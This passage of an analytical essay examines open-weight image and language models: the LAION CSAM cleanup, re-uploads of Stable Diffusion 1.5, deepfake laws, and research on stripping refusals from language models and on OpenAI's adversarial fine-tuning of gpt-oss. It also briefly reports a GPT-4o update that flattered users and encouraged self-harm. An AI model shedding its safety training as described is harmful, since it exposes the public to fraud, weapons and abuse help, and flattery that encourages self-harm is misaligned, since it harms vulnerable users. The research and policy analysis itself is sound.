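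LAION withdrew the collection just before the report came out, according to Fortune (2023), and the researchers reported the original links to the police. In August 2024, LAION published a cleaned version, having deleted more than 2,000 links with help from the Stanford group and child-protection organisations in Canada and Britain (ABC News, *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*).

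A list of links is easy to correct, but the correction doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded. It also doesn't change models trained on the old list, because training has already adjusted their weights. Kamachee and colleagues note that models trained on the original collection are still in common use.

David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". It is uncertain how much the CSAM in the training data had affected them. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, the report says it probably had some influence, but not necessarily a drastic one beyond the models' ability to combine sexual activity with children. The report also says that pictures repeated in the data were a problem because they could reinforce the images of specific victims.

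### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Thiel's group had called an older version of Stable Diffusion, version 1.5, the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery". People could download it from the Hugging Face page of Runway, a New York company that had helped develop Stable Diffusion. Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, according to The Star's version of the ABC News story (2024). LAION announced its cleaned collection the next day.

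Runway called its removal of the model a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". Only days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still public. The timing suggests that outside pressure contributed to the decision, although Runway may have been planning to retire the model anyway.

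Someone had already tried to remove the same page through *Legal issue(s)*, a takedown request on Hugging Face. Commenters blamed Stability AI for the request and reported that it had been reversed. One called Runway's model a "pirated copy" of Stability AI's, so the dispute seems to have been about who could publish the model rather than about abuse.

By August 2024 the model was nearly two years old and had been widely copied. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, a page on the same site, offers a file identical to Runway's original for stated purposes such as testing old models. In a forum thread titled *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, the user aki0327 asked for help because Runway's page had disappeared. The first reply gave the address of another page with the same content.

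That replacement page became very popular. Hugging Face's *Image Generation*, a list of models from March 2026, shows a figure of 1.51 million beside it, apparently a download count, compared with 1.78 million for SDXL and 86,500 for the much newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Such counts can include repeated and automatic downloads, and they don't show how people used the model. Still, Runway's withdrawal clearly didn't end demand for version 1.5 or make it hard to find.

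Acting sooner might not have helped much. Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice after 11 days, and users had already copied it.

Hugging Face could do more than Runway, because it can remove copies uploaded by anyone. It could find exact copies by comparing file hashes. But Comfy-Org also offers a version of the model converted to a more compact number format. That file has a different hash, so Hugging Face would need other ways to recognise altered copies.

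Removing only the popular copies could still have a large effect. According to Hugging Face (2026), the 200 most downloaded models on the site, about 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each. One of the other re-uploads of version 1.5 had only about 1,070 downloads. If Hugging Face removed the page with 1.51 million downloads, some of its users might not look for another, but others would probably make a new page popular.

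Operators have the most control when the model runs on their own computers. DeepInfra, which runs models for paying customers, replaced version 1.5 with a newer one "due to low usage" and now redirects old requests to the replacement, according to its *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page. Nobody had to delete a file for the change to take effect. This control can still fail if an operator uses it carelessly. After an investigation by 404 Media, Civitai's image generator began blocking sexual requests that named certain celebrities, but it still produced sexual images of others.

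Governments can put pressure on these operators too. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued to shut down a group of websites that made AI nudes of women and girls. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), AI Forensics' tests of Hugging Face's browser tools prompted scrutiny from regulators in the EU and Britain. If a site closes such a tool, people who can't run the model at home lose access to it, even though the weights remain public.

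### Whether later restraint is pointless

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. According to this argument, someone who wants to make fake sexual videos needs only one model that can do it, and Wan is already available and can't be recalled. If the next developer carefully filters its training data, that person can use Wan instead, while honest users get a more limited model. The same reasoning applies to a site that deletes a LoRA when another site still has it.

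Their main reply is that inconvenience stops people who aren't very determined. Suppose there are n ways to make a fake, which take efforts e₁, e₂, …, eₙ, and a person is willing to spend effort v. They go ahead if:

v > min(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

Removing an option stops people only if it was the easiest one, and then only those who won't make the extra effort that the next easiest requires. Suppose one website takes five minutes to use, another takes six, and installing a model at home takes three hours. Closing the first website would stop almost nobody, but closing both would stop everyone unwilling to spend three hours.

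Studies of online piracy offer some support for this. Kamachee and colleagues cite a rise of 11% to 14% in legal sales, a figure from a 2023 Hudson Institute policy memo by Michael Smith. In describing the relevant study, the memo gives only the higher figure, and it is for e-books. *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (Reimers, 2016) compared how sales of books changed after they gained protection with how sales of other books changed. It found that e-book sales rose by more than 14%, mostly because protection prevented casual copying rather than professional piracy.

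Other results in the memo show why the number of remaining alternatives matters. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, which Smith co-wrote, found that blocking The Pirate Bay, then a leading piracy site, had little effect in Britain. Users went to other piracy sites, used copies of the blocked one or got round the block. When Britain blocked 19 major sites, people who had used them increased their use of paid streaming by 12% on average. By this comparison, Civitai's ban might achieve little while Hugging Face hosts re-uploaded models. But closing a single dominant site can sometimes help. After the US authorities shut down Megaupload, the largest site of its kind, three film studios' digital revenue rose by 6.5% to 8.5%, although many of the same films were still available elsewhere.

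The blocking study also suggests that heavy users respond to blocking, not only casual ones. The heaviest users of the 19 blocked sites increased their visits to paid services by 23.6%, compared with 3.5% for the lightest. The lightest users had lost less, so the difference doesn't show that heavy users are easier to deter.

The piracy studies count people who switched to paying. Fake nudes of a classmate have no legal substitute, so the percentages can't predict how many people would give up trying to make them. A film pirate also has to find a new file for every film, whereas someone who has downloaded an image model can make any number of pictures with it, so removing the download affects only people who don't have it yet. The comparison with piracy works better for nudifying websites, because users have to return to them every time.

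Kamachee and colleagues mention that many perpetrators are teenagers, which is a good reason to shut down the easy-to-use tools. It gives less reason to expect that restraint by the next developer would help much, because the app makers have the skill to keep using an older model and the teenagers would hardly notice the difference.

Their argument about early defaults is that the first widely available model shapes what users expect and what other developers build. Their example is LAION-5B, which developers had already used to train many models before anyone cleaned it. This is a strong argument for care at the first release, but it also helps explain why care came too late with Stable Diffusion 2.x. Most users rejected that version because they already had version 1, so a safer model has to offer users something else they want.

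Withholding a model matters most when it can do something that released models can't. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion were already public in 2024, but the IWF found almost no AI videos of child sexual abuse that year. In 2025 it found thousands. Open video models probably contributed to that increase, so withholding them could still have reduced harm. A developer whose model is no better than Wan has a stronger case that withholding it would change little.

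### Why "good enough" lasts

Old weights can lose importance without anyone withdrawing them. People move to models that make better pictures, and software makers stop supporting the old ones. Comfy-Org describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as "several major generational upgrades behind", and an offender who wants realistic video has little use for it.

Offenders may abandon an old model, but this offers only limited reassurance. The danger grows if they switch to a better open one, and they would have more reason to keep old models if developers stopped releasing better ones openly.

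Sexual images of real people also don't need to be state of the art to do harm. They only have to be recognisable as the victim, and as Ding and Suresh point out, even an obvious fake can injure her. Repairing a flaw in a computer system may stop a program that exploits it from working, but a woman has no similar way to stop an image model from depicting her. A model that could produce a humiliating likeness of her in 2022 can still produce one now.

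Old models also have practical advantages. Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on cheap hardware, and people with collections of LoRA files made for it have a reason to keep the old weights. That reason can fade slowly as they remake their favourite LoRA files for newer models.

### Pictures that remain after the model has gone

If every copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared, nobody could make new pictures with it, which would protect possible future victims. But the pictures already made, including those of past victims, would still be on people's phones and on websites.

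A website can delete a picture even if the model that made it remains public, and can use the picture's hash to stop people from posting it again. That may be most of what some victims need, especially if only a few people had the picture. But somebody who still has the model can make a new picture of the same woman, and the hashes of the old pictures won't match it. She may have to report each new picture separately.

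How much a victim can recover depends partly on how far the fake picture spread before anyone acted. If a boy deletes it before sending it to anyone, he may prevent most of the harm. Once he has sent it to his class, the school can make him delete his own copy, but it can't be sure it has found all the others, and his classmates have already seen the picture.

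## Scattered victims and the slow response of law and industry

A woman who reports a sexual deepfake of herself has to draw attention to it. She has to tell the website where the picture is, the police may ask for the file, and a reporter who covers her campaign may tell thousands of people that it exists. So she has a reason to stay silent even if she wants the picture gone. Many other women may be staying silent for the same reason, and none of them can tell how many there are.

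In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to act in their common interest because each member bears the full burden of her own effort but shares the benefit with everyone else. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily. Victims of deepfakes are numerous, mostly strangers to one another, and often don't know who made the pictures. The companies are few, and Kamachee and colleagues call developers and model-sharing sites the "critical bottlenecks" in the supply of models.

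On this account, a person campaigns for a law only if:

p × b > c

Here p is the chance that her own effort changes the outcome, b is what the change is worth to her, and c is the burden of campaigning. Suppose a law would be worth $1,000 to each of 100,000 women, but the time and unwanted attention involved in speaking out would be as bad for each of them as losing $5,000. None of them would campaign, even if she were certain to succeed alone. If the law would cost five companies $10 million each, any of them would gladly spend $1 million to stop it. The law would be worth $100 million to the women and cost the companies $50 million, but only the companies would have a reason to act.

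Olson's theory works best for small individual losses, such as a slightly higher price, whereas a sexual deepfake can do severe harm. But a new law can rarely undo what has already happened to a victim, so most of the benefit goes to people who don't yet know they will be victims. Speaking out may also be hardest for the women who were hurt most.

Research on image-based sexual abuse suggests why some victims stay silent. Ding and Suresh point out that takedown procedures make survivors responsible for getting the material removed, but some don't want to report the abuse or deal with the police, or lack the money and energy for a long dispute. They also cite evidence that people often blame the victims of sexual deepfakes, which makes victims less likely to seek help.

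But some victims organised. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nudes of her, campaigned for the federal Take It Down Act. *Regulating Deepfake Porn Impacts the Sex Work Industry* (Thakker, 2026) notes that celebrities such as Paris Hilton and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have been central to the debate, while sex workers, who earn their living from their likeness, have been largely absent. Some lawmakers were victims themselves. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a 2024 investigation that found tens of thousands of deepfake porn images depicting 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women.

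There is less evidence that organised companies held the laws back. Meta and Snap publicly supported the Take It Down Act. xAI has challenged a Minnesota ban on undressing software in court, but only after the ban had passed. The theory therefore explains why so many victims stayed silent better than why legislators took so long.

### From first harm to enforceable duty

The table gives the delay in years, counted both from December 2017, when Cole reported on the first deepfakes, and from August 2022, when Stable Diffusion came out.

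| Law | Applies from | Years since 2017 report / 2022 release | Whom it reaches | Status and known enforcement in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's 2024 amendments | October 2024 | 6.8 / 2.2 | People who make, share, buy, keep or watch sexual deepfakes | In force. Arrests in 2024 were mostly of teenagers, some under an earlier law |
| Arkansas Act 827 | 2025 | about 7.5 / about 3 | Developers and providers of image generators without reasonable safeguards | Enacted. No known case |
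| UK offence of creating intimate images | February 2026 | 8.2 / 3.5 | People who make or request such an image of an adult | In force |
| US Take It Down Act | Crimes: May 2025. Platform duty: May 2026 | 8.4 / 3.7 for the platform duty | People who publish the images, and platforms that host them | In force. Warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026 |
| UK offence on CSAM image generators | 2026 | about 8.5 / about 4 | People who make, adapt, possess or supply one | Enacted. Start date unclear |
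| EU ban on nudifying and CSAM systems | December 2026 | 9.0 / 4.3 | Providers of the systems, and professional users | In force. Regulators sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta |

Four years from Stable Diffusion to a binding European ban isn't especially slow for legislation, but the first deepfakes appeared nine years before the ban, and that delay is harder to excuse. The table leaves out some earlier laws aimed at individuals. Britain extended its law on indecent photographs of children to realistic computer-made images in 1994, and Virginia added fake images to its law on sharing nudes without consent in 2019. Legislators have been much slower to put duties on the companies that supply the tools.

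### Whom the laws reach

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are real or fake. It also gives a platform 48 hours from a victim's request to remove an image and its copies. Before the Act, federal criminal law did not directly address non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), according to Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal deadline, and in September it was still explaining to victims how to report a platform that missed it, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

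The Act requires platforms to remove a picture only after a victim finds and reports it, and it gives victims no way to remove the model that made it. According to Thakker, even a slight alteration can defeat the hash matching that removal services use, so a victim may have to report every version.

State laws have much the same gap. Ding and colleagues read 63 enacted laws from 44 states and found that only five explicitly targeted technology companies or tools. The California and New York laws cover the sites where pictures appear. Tennessee bans tools designed to make the illegal material. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue a tool's developer or provider if somebody has used the tool to make such material and the company lacked reasonable safeguards. A nudifying app that nobody has used yet could therefore be illegal in Tennessee but not open to a lawsuit in Arkansas. The developer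 of a general image generator is more exposed in Arkansas, because liability there doesn't depend on what the tool was designed to do. The Texas law punishes individuals and mentions AI developers in an exemption, so it may put little pressure on developers.

Minnesota passed a broader ban in May 2026 that forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other software from letting people use it to "nudify" a picture. Ding and colleagues read the ban as covering apps and websites but not the models behind them.

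In Britain, making a sexual deepfake of an adult became a crime on 6 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*. Sharing one was already illegal. The regulator Ofcom could investigate Grok because the social network X had built it in, but a chatbot with its own website could fall outside the Online Safety Act. The government promised that month to close the gap.

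The British offence on image generators is now part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of five years, according to *IWF Warns*, a summary of press reports by the Lebanese outlet Al-Ahed News. The law firm PCB Byrne explains in *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) that other parts of the Act took effect on 6 November, but it isn't clear whether this one did. The offence covers systems adapted to produce CSAM, such as a LoRA trained on images of a known victim, so it probably doesn't apply to the developer of the general model that was adapted.

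### The European test and open weights

The European ban comes closest to reaching base-model developers. It covers sexual deepfakes of identifiable people as well as CSAM. According to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider breaks the rule if it offers a system intended to produce such material, or if anyone could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from its system and it has no adequate safeguards. On this reading, being able to produce the material doesn't by itself make a system illegal.

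That second route applies only if users can get the material "without requiring significant technical modification" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For open weights, much depends on what counts as significant. Switching off Stable Diffusion's separate filter took a small edit, which a regulator might well call insignificant. Fine-tuning a model on hundreds of pictures sounds more like a significant modification. Loading someone else's LoRA is hard to classify, because it takes the user almost no effort but changes the model a lot. If regulators decide that a LoRA is a significant modification, a developer could comply by filtering its training data, even if hobbyists then put the missing content back.

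The official explanation of the ban, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, mentions open releases once. When users get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the text gives "open-source releases" as an example. This is sensible, since nobody can recall downloaded weights. But it also means that a developer may have to do less about misuse because it chose a release it can't undo, which makes the duty to take precautions before release more important.

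Publishing weights alone may also fall outside the ban. The amended Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists "AI systems" and "general-purpose AI models" separately, and the ban applies to systems. A company that builds an app on Alibaba's Wan clearly provides a system, but it is less certain that Alibaba does so by posting the weights. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

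Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two. A nudifying business with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face at most €70,000. The ban also mostly leaves private individuals to national criminal law.

None of the laws in the table names model-sharing sites. In Britain, a prosecutor might treat hosting a CSAM generator as "supplying" it, and Tennessee's ban on distributing such tools might cover a site too, but both laws would be easier to apply to the person who uploaded the file. Payment companies forced Civitai to remove its models of real people before any of these laws did.

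### Other explanations for the delay

American free-speech law makes it risky to regulate tools that people also use lawfully. xAI argues in its lawsuit that Minnesota's ban violates the First Amendment. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, has no sympathy for the company or for nudifying apps, but thinks the ban is "ridiculously overbroad". Thakker worries that, because the Take It Down Act requires no verification of requests, a stranger could have a sex worker's lawful pictures removed, and that platforms that fear penalties may delete too much. After a 2018 American law made sites liable for promoting prostitution, several banned sex workers altogether.

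Free speech protection was probably not the main cause of the delay, because Britain protects speech less strongly and did not act much sooner. It made creating a deepfake of an adult a crime nine months after the United States made publishing one a federal crime. Free speech protection better explains why so few American laws apply to toolmakers.

Platform immunity also explains only part of the delay. Section 230, an American law from 1996, protects websites from most liability for what their users post, which helps explain why victims needed a new law before they could force a platform to remove a picture. But Europe has no immunity as broad, and its ban came even later. Immunity for websites also didn't prevent lawmakers from passing laws against the people who make the pictures.

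Many nudifying sites are run anonymously or from abroad, which makes laws hard to enforce. On the first day of the European ban, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still available, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. Some delays have nothing to do with foreign criminals, as three countries hadn't appointed a regulator 15 months after the deadline and 11 had only temporary ones.

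Governments could also have gone after the companies that these sites rely on. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudifying websites, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them and that Google's sign-in service worked on 53. All three companies are American and easy to locate. Mr. Deepfakes, a site with more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after one service provider cut it off.

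Encryption hides some of the private sharing, but much of this trade was easy to find. In one test cited by Ding and colleagues, a researcher made 6,000 Google searches for the names of 100 public figures followed by the word "deepfake". More than 99% returned a deepfake pornography site on the first page. In 2026, another group found 55 apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress people. The apps had over 705 million downloads, though many users may have wanted them for something else. Google and Apple removed dozens of the apps after press coverage. Forty-seven state attorneys general had already asked search engines and payment companies to act in 2025.

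Weak policing and disbelief of victims are harder to separate from the scattered-victims explanation, because they reinforce each other. If the police dismiss one complaint, the next victim has less reason to make one. Official numbers then stay low, and legislators see a small problem. This seems the most convincing account of the years before 2022, when the pictures were easy to find but officials had few formal complaints.

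### A month in South Korea

South Korea already had a law against sexual deepfakes. In 2020, after the public learned that men in private Telegram chat rooms had blackmailed women and girls into making sexual videos, parliament made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake with intent to distribute it. The maximum sentence was five years.

In late August 2024, reporters and students exposed a large network of Telegram groups in which members shared deepfakes of women they knew, often sorted by school or university. Lists of affected schools spread online. On 26 September, South Korea's National Assembly made it a crime to buy, keep or watch sexual deepfakes, with up to three years in prison. It also raised the maximum sentence for making them to seven years and removed the requirement to prove that the maker meant to distribute them.

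The lists may have weakened victims' reasons for staying silent. They named schools, so a student could join a protest without revealing whether there was a picture of her. Thousands of others could see that they might be next, which gave them a reason to act before anything happened to them.

Other countries may find this hard to copy. South Korea had a law to amend, experienced campaigners, and fresh memories of the earlier case. Making an existing penalty harsher is also much simpler than deciding what duties a model developer has to strangers. The 2024 amendments applied to makers, sharers and viewers, many of them teenagers, but did not regulate the tools. The police opened an investigation into Telegram, which apologised and removed 25 videos at the regulator's request. Telegram's ordinary group chats aren't end-to-end encrypted, so the company could remove what it hosted once it chose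 to cooperate.

### Feared harms sometimes came first

Companies and governments have responded to the dangers of language models without waiting for victims. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because people might misuse it. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government, partly out of concern about biological weapons and cyberattacks. The same order dealt with NCII by asking for technical guidance.

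The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, published the resulting report in 2024. Ding and Suresh criticise it for recommending methods that mainly suit large companies' models. Blocking words in a prompt, for example, cannot stop an app whose users supply only a photograph.

Europe also addressed large-scale risks before nudifying systems. From August 2025, the AI Act required developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The ban on nudifying systems took effect 16 months later. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the ban was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025.

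Officials were willing to put duties on developers for harms that hadn't happened, while the duties for sexual deepfakes fell mostly on the people who shared them. This doesn't prove that governments cared less about women than about hypothetical attacks. A catastrophe could kill far more people, including legislators, and leading AI developers were among those warning about it. A duty to file reports is also easier to accept than a ban, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

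### Whether being visible helped

The harm in sexual deepfakes was visible from the start, yet most of the laws took years. Responses came quickly only when a large audience was watching the same place at once. Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in February 2018, about two months after Cole's article. When sexual deepfakes drew wide attention in South Korea, its parliament responded in a month.

The Grok episode had a similar effect in Europe. Its targets included Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the European Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland opened investigations. By March 2026, EU governments had added a ban to their negotiating position on a bill mainly meant to postpone other AI rules, and the ban applied by December. Britain's new offence took effect within weeks of the scandal, but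 Parliament had passed it the year before, so public anger can only have affected when it took effect.

In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi calls the European prohibitions rushed and says legislators bypassed the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing its list of bans. Using that procedure might have settled more of the questions about open weights, but it might also have taken much longer.

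These bursts of attention all centred on places where people could see the pictures: a Reddit forum, Telegram groups and X. Civitai's LoRA files attracted less attention, partly because the abuse happened on other people's computers. The site kept offering models of real people until May 2025.

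## What carries over to open-weight language models

Lawmakers noticed sexual deepfakes because people could see them, and text has no equivalent. But nobody could withdraw Stable Diffusion once its weights were on other people's computers, and the same is true of an open-weight language model. The table grades the lessons that depend on open release. "Supported" means researchers have seen the same thing in text models, "partly supported" means the evidence is mixed or incomplete, and "untested" means nobody appears to have measured it.

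| Lesson from media generators | Grade for text models | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users can remove safeguards added after training | Supported | Thousands of altered models are public |
| A small group alters models for a large audience | Supported | About 1,300 accounts supplied 43 million downloads |
| A developer can't recall released weights | Supported | Other people keep and republish copies |
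| Testing only the original model misses what users can turn it into | Supported, mainly by one model | Fine-tuning took it from zero to above expert level on one biology test |
| Filtering training data does little against fine-tuning | Partly supported | Filtering protected much better against relearning biology than against relearning pictures |
| Hosting sites can limit the supply of harmful versions | Partly supported | A few accounts make most copies, but nobody has measured what removing them does |
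| Inconvenience reduces misuse | Untested | The evidence is indirect |
| Gradual release lets developers fix problems in time | Untested for recent models | GPT-2 is the main precedent |

### Models that no longer refuse

Developers train language models to refuse requests for help with things such as fraud and explosives. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so users can't switch it off as they can with Stable Diffusion's separate filter. But they can remove it by changing the weights again. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.

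Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for text models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had removed such restrictions. By 9 September 2025, 1,303 accounts had posted 8,608 matching repositories (pages where users publish model files). These had 43.1 million recorded downloads, nearly three times the number for Civitai's celebrity models. Some people were counted more than once because they downloaded a model again for a new computer. For comparison, one popular unaltered model from Alibaba had 38.4 million downloads.

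The search probably caught some models that refuse as often as the originals, since its terms included "roleplay" and doubtful cases were kept. To check, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. One poorly trained unaltered model complied with 39%, and excluding it lowers the unaltered average to about 14%.

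Sokhansanj favoured large, recent models from each family when choosing the 20 to test, so the 80% figure isn't an estimate for all 8,608. The test also counted partial answers as compliance and didn't check whether the answers would work. It is good evidence that people can remove refusals, but weak evidence about how much the resulting models help a criminal.

There are some signs that criminals are interested in open-weight language models. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted help with scam calls was referred to a tool that removes refusals. These are anecdotes, and NPR notes that people have also used ordinary closed chatbots to plan mass violence.

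### Copies and the accounts that make them

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs separated the people who alter text models from those who republish them. It found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run at home, on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used a language model to sort them, and no person checked the accuracy of the sorting. Other counts differ, partly because researchers define an altered model differently. According to 10a Labs, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, identified about 11,000.

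Altering a model has become much easier. A tool released in late 2025 automated the work, and the number of new, original altered models rose from about 89 a month to 338. According to NPR, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one common method by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

10a Labs argues that removing an original "does not meaningfully reduce availability" because originals have an average of 2.4 copies each. But the number of copies varies widely. One account's 192 originals averaged more than nine copies each (about 1,800 in total), while everyone else's averaged about 1.9. Some originals may have had none, and removing one of those could make it hard to find.

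An account that had published 936 model copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says copies of those models remain elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many there were after the account disappeared, or whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account. The case therefore doesn't show what a determined hosting site could achieve.

Hugging Face might achieve more by acting against the accounts that republish models, because three of them made 52% of the copies. At least 1,055 accounts had altered models, and most of those had published only one. But one of the three republishers had put more than 26,000 models on the site, and only 364 of them were among the altered copies, so closing its account would mostly remove ordinary models.

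Hugging Face seems to be the main source of altered text models, although both counts relied on it and so can't show what share is elsewhere. Sokhansanj judges the alternatives far less popular. Thousands of altered models were still listed in May, which suggests that Hugging Face doesn't delete models just for having their refusals removed. Hosting these models is easier to defend than hosting a LoRA of a woman who never agreed to it, because security researchers and police also use models that don't refuse. A moderator can see that a LoRA depicts a named person, but not what somebody will ask a general language model to do.

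10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended altered models. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, such as programs for generating malware. The rest could serve malicious or legitimate purposes. These figures are based on what the programs were designed to do, so they don't measure crimes committed with them.

People were publishing about 30 such programs a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the automated tool came out, around when Ollama, a program for running models at home, made altered models easier to install. About 43% of the programs mention Ollama in their instructions, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. If 10a Labs is right about the cause, convenience mattered more than the number of altered models, much as it had with Stable Diffusion. But the timing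 could be a coincidence, and no one has tested whether making altered text models harder to install would reduce misuse.

### Keeping dangerous biology out of the training data

Removing pictures of children from an image model's training data gave almost no protection once users fine-tuned the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had more success with text in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to dangerous biology.

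The stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words and phrases, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a second program to keep harmless documents in the final phase, where it removed only 4.96%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test. In a version where the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities such as common-sense reasoning.

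The researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had removed. This took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. The models resisted substantially throughout, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had failed within several hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, but it didn't bring back the filtered knowledge.

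O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as using toxic language. This might also explain why filtering has worked less well for image models. An image model that can draw people needs only a few examples to learn a new face, but a language model can't work out the details of a particular virus from general knowledge of English.

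The protection has limits even for biology. Anyone who can run a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more, so O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material. They estimate that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars. That cost would deter many individuals, but not those who could download a model someone else had already altered.

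An attacker can also give the model the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, made them worse at using the abstract. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

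O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it without a model. That is only partly reassuring, because many novices in the laboratory trial had the internet and still chose the wrong materials. A model that helped them apply what they found could be useful even if it had not learned that information in training. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) know of no direct test in large models of how much worse a filtered model with a search tool does than an unfiltered one on complicated tasks.

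The *Deep Ignorance* experiment also used small models and multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show that filtering would stop a much more capable model from helping with a real project. OpenAI got a less encouraging result with a larger open-weight language model, gpt-oss. It used about half as much data from several biology datasets to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because half of a dataset can still contain most of its facts.

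### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't withdraw gpt-oss in the same way, so it had to look for dangerous modifications before it released the weights in August 2025. Casper and colleagues say gpt-oss has more than 3 million downloads a month.

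*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the larger version of gpt-oss to answer dangerous requests and to do as well as possible at biology and hacking. The researchers imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

On one set of questions about making biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. A developer that tested only the released model could have mistaken its refusals for a lack of ability.

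The altered model beat o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In outside tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight rival. Fine-tuning hardly improved its hacking. Neither the altered model nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

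OpenAI rates a model's biological risk as "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in biology or hacking. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology.

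OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so the test probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But an attacker might find better training data or give the model better tools, so the absolute danger could be greater than OpenAI measured. OpenAI was also judging a model it wanted to release, although it had outside help with some tests. The hacking result is now old. NPR reported in May 2026 that the best closed models were becoming good at exploiting software flaws, and that open models were less than a year behind.

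Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem of the moving baseline and warn developers to consider absolute as well as added risk, even though OpenAI had just used the comparison with rival models to support a release.

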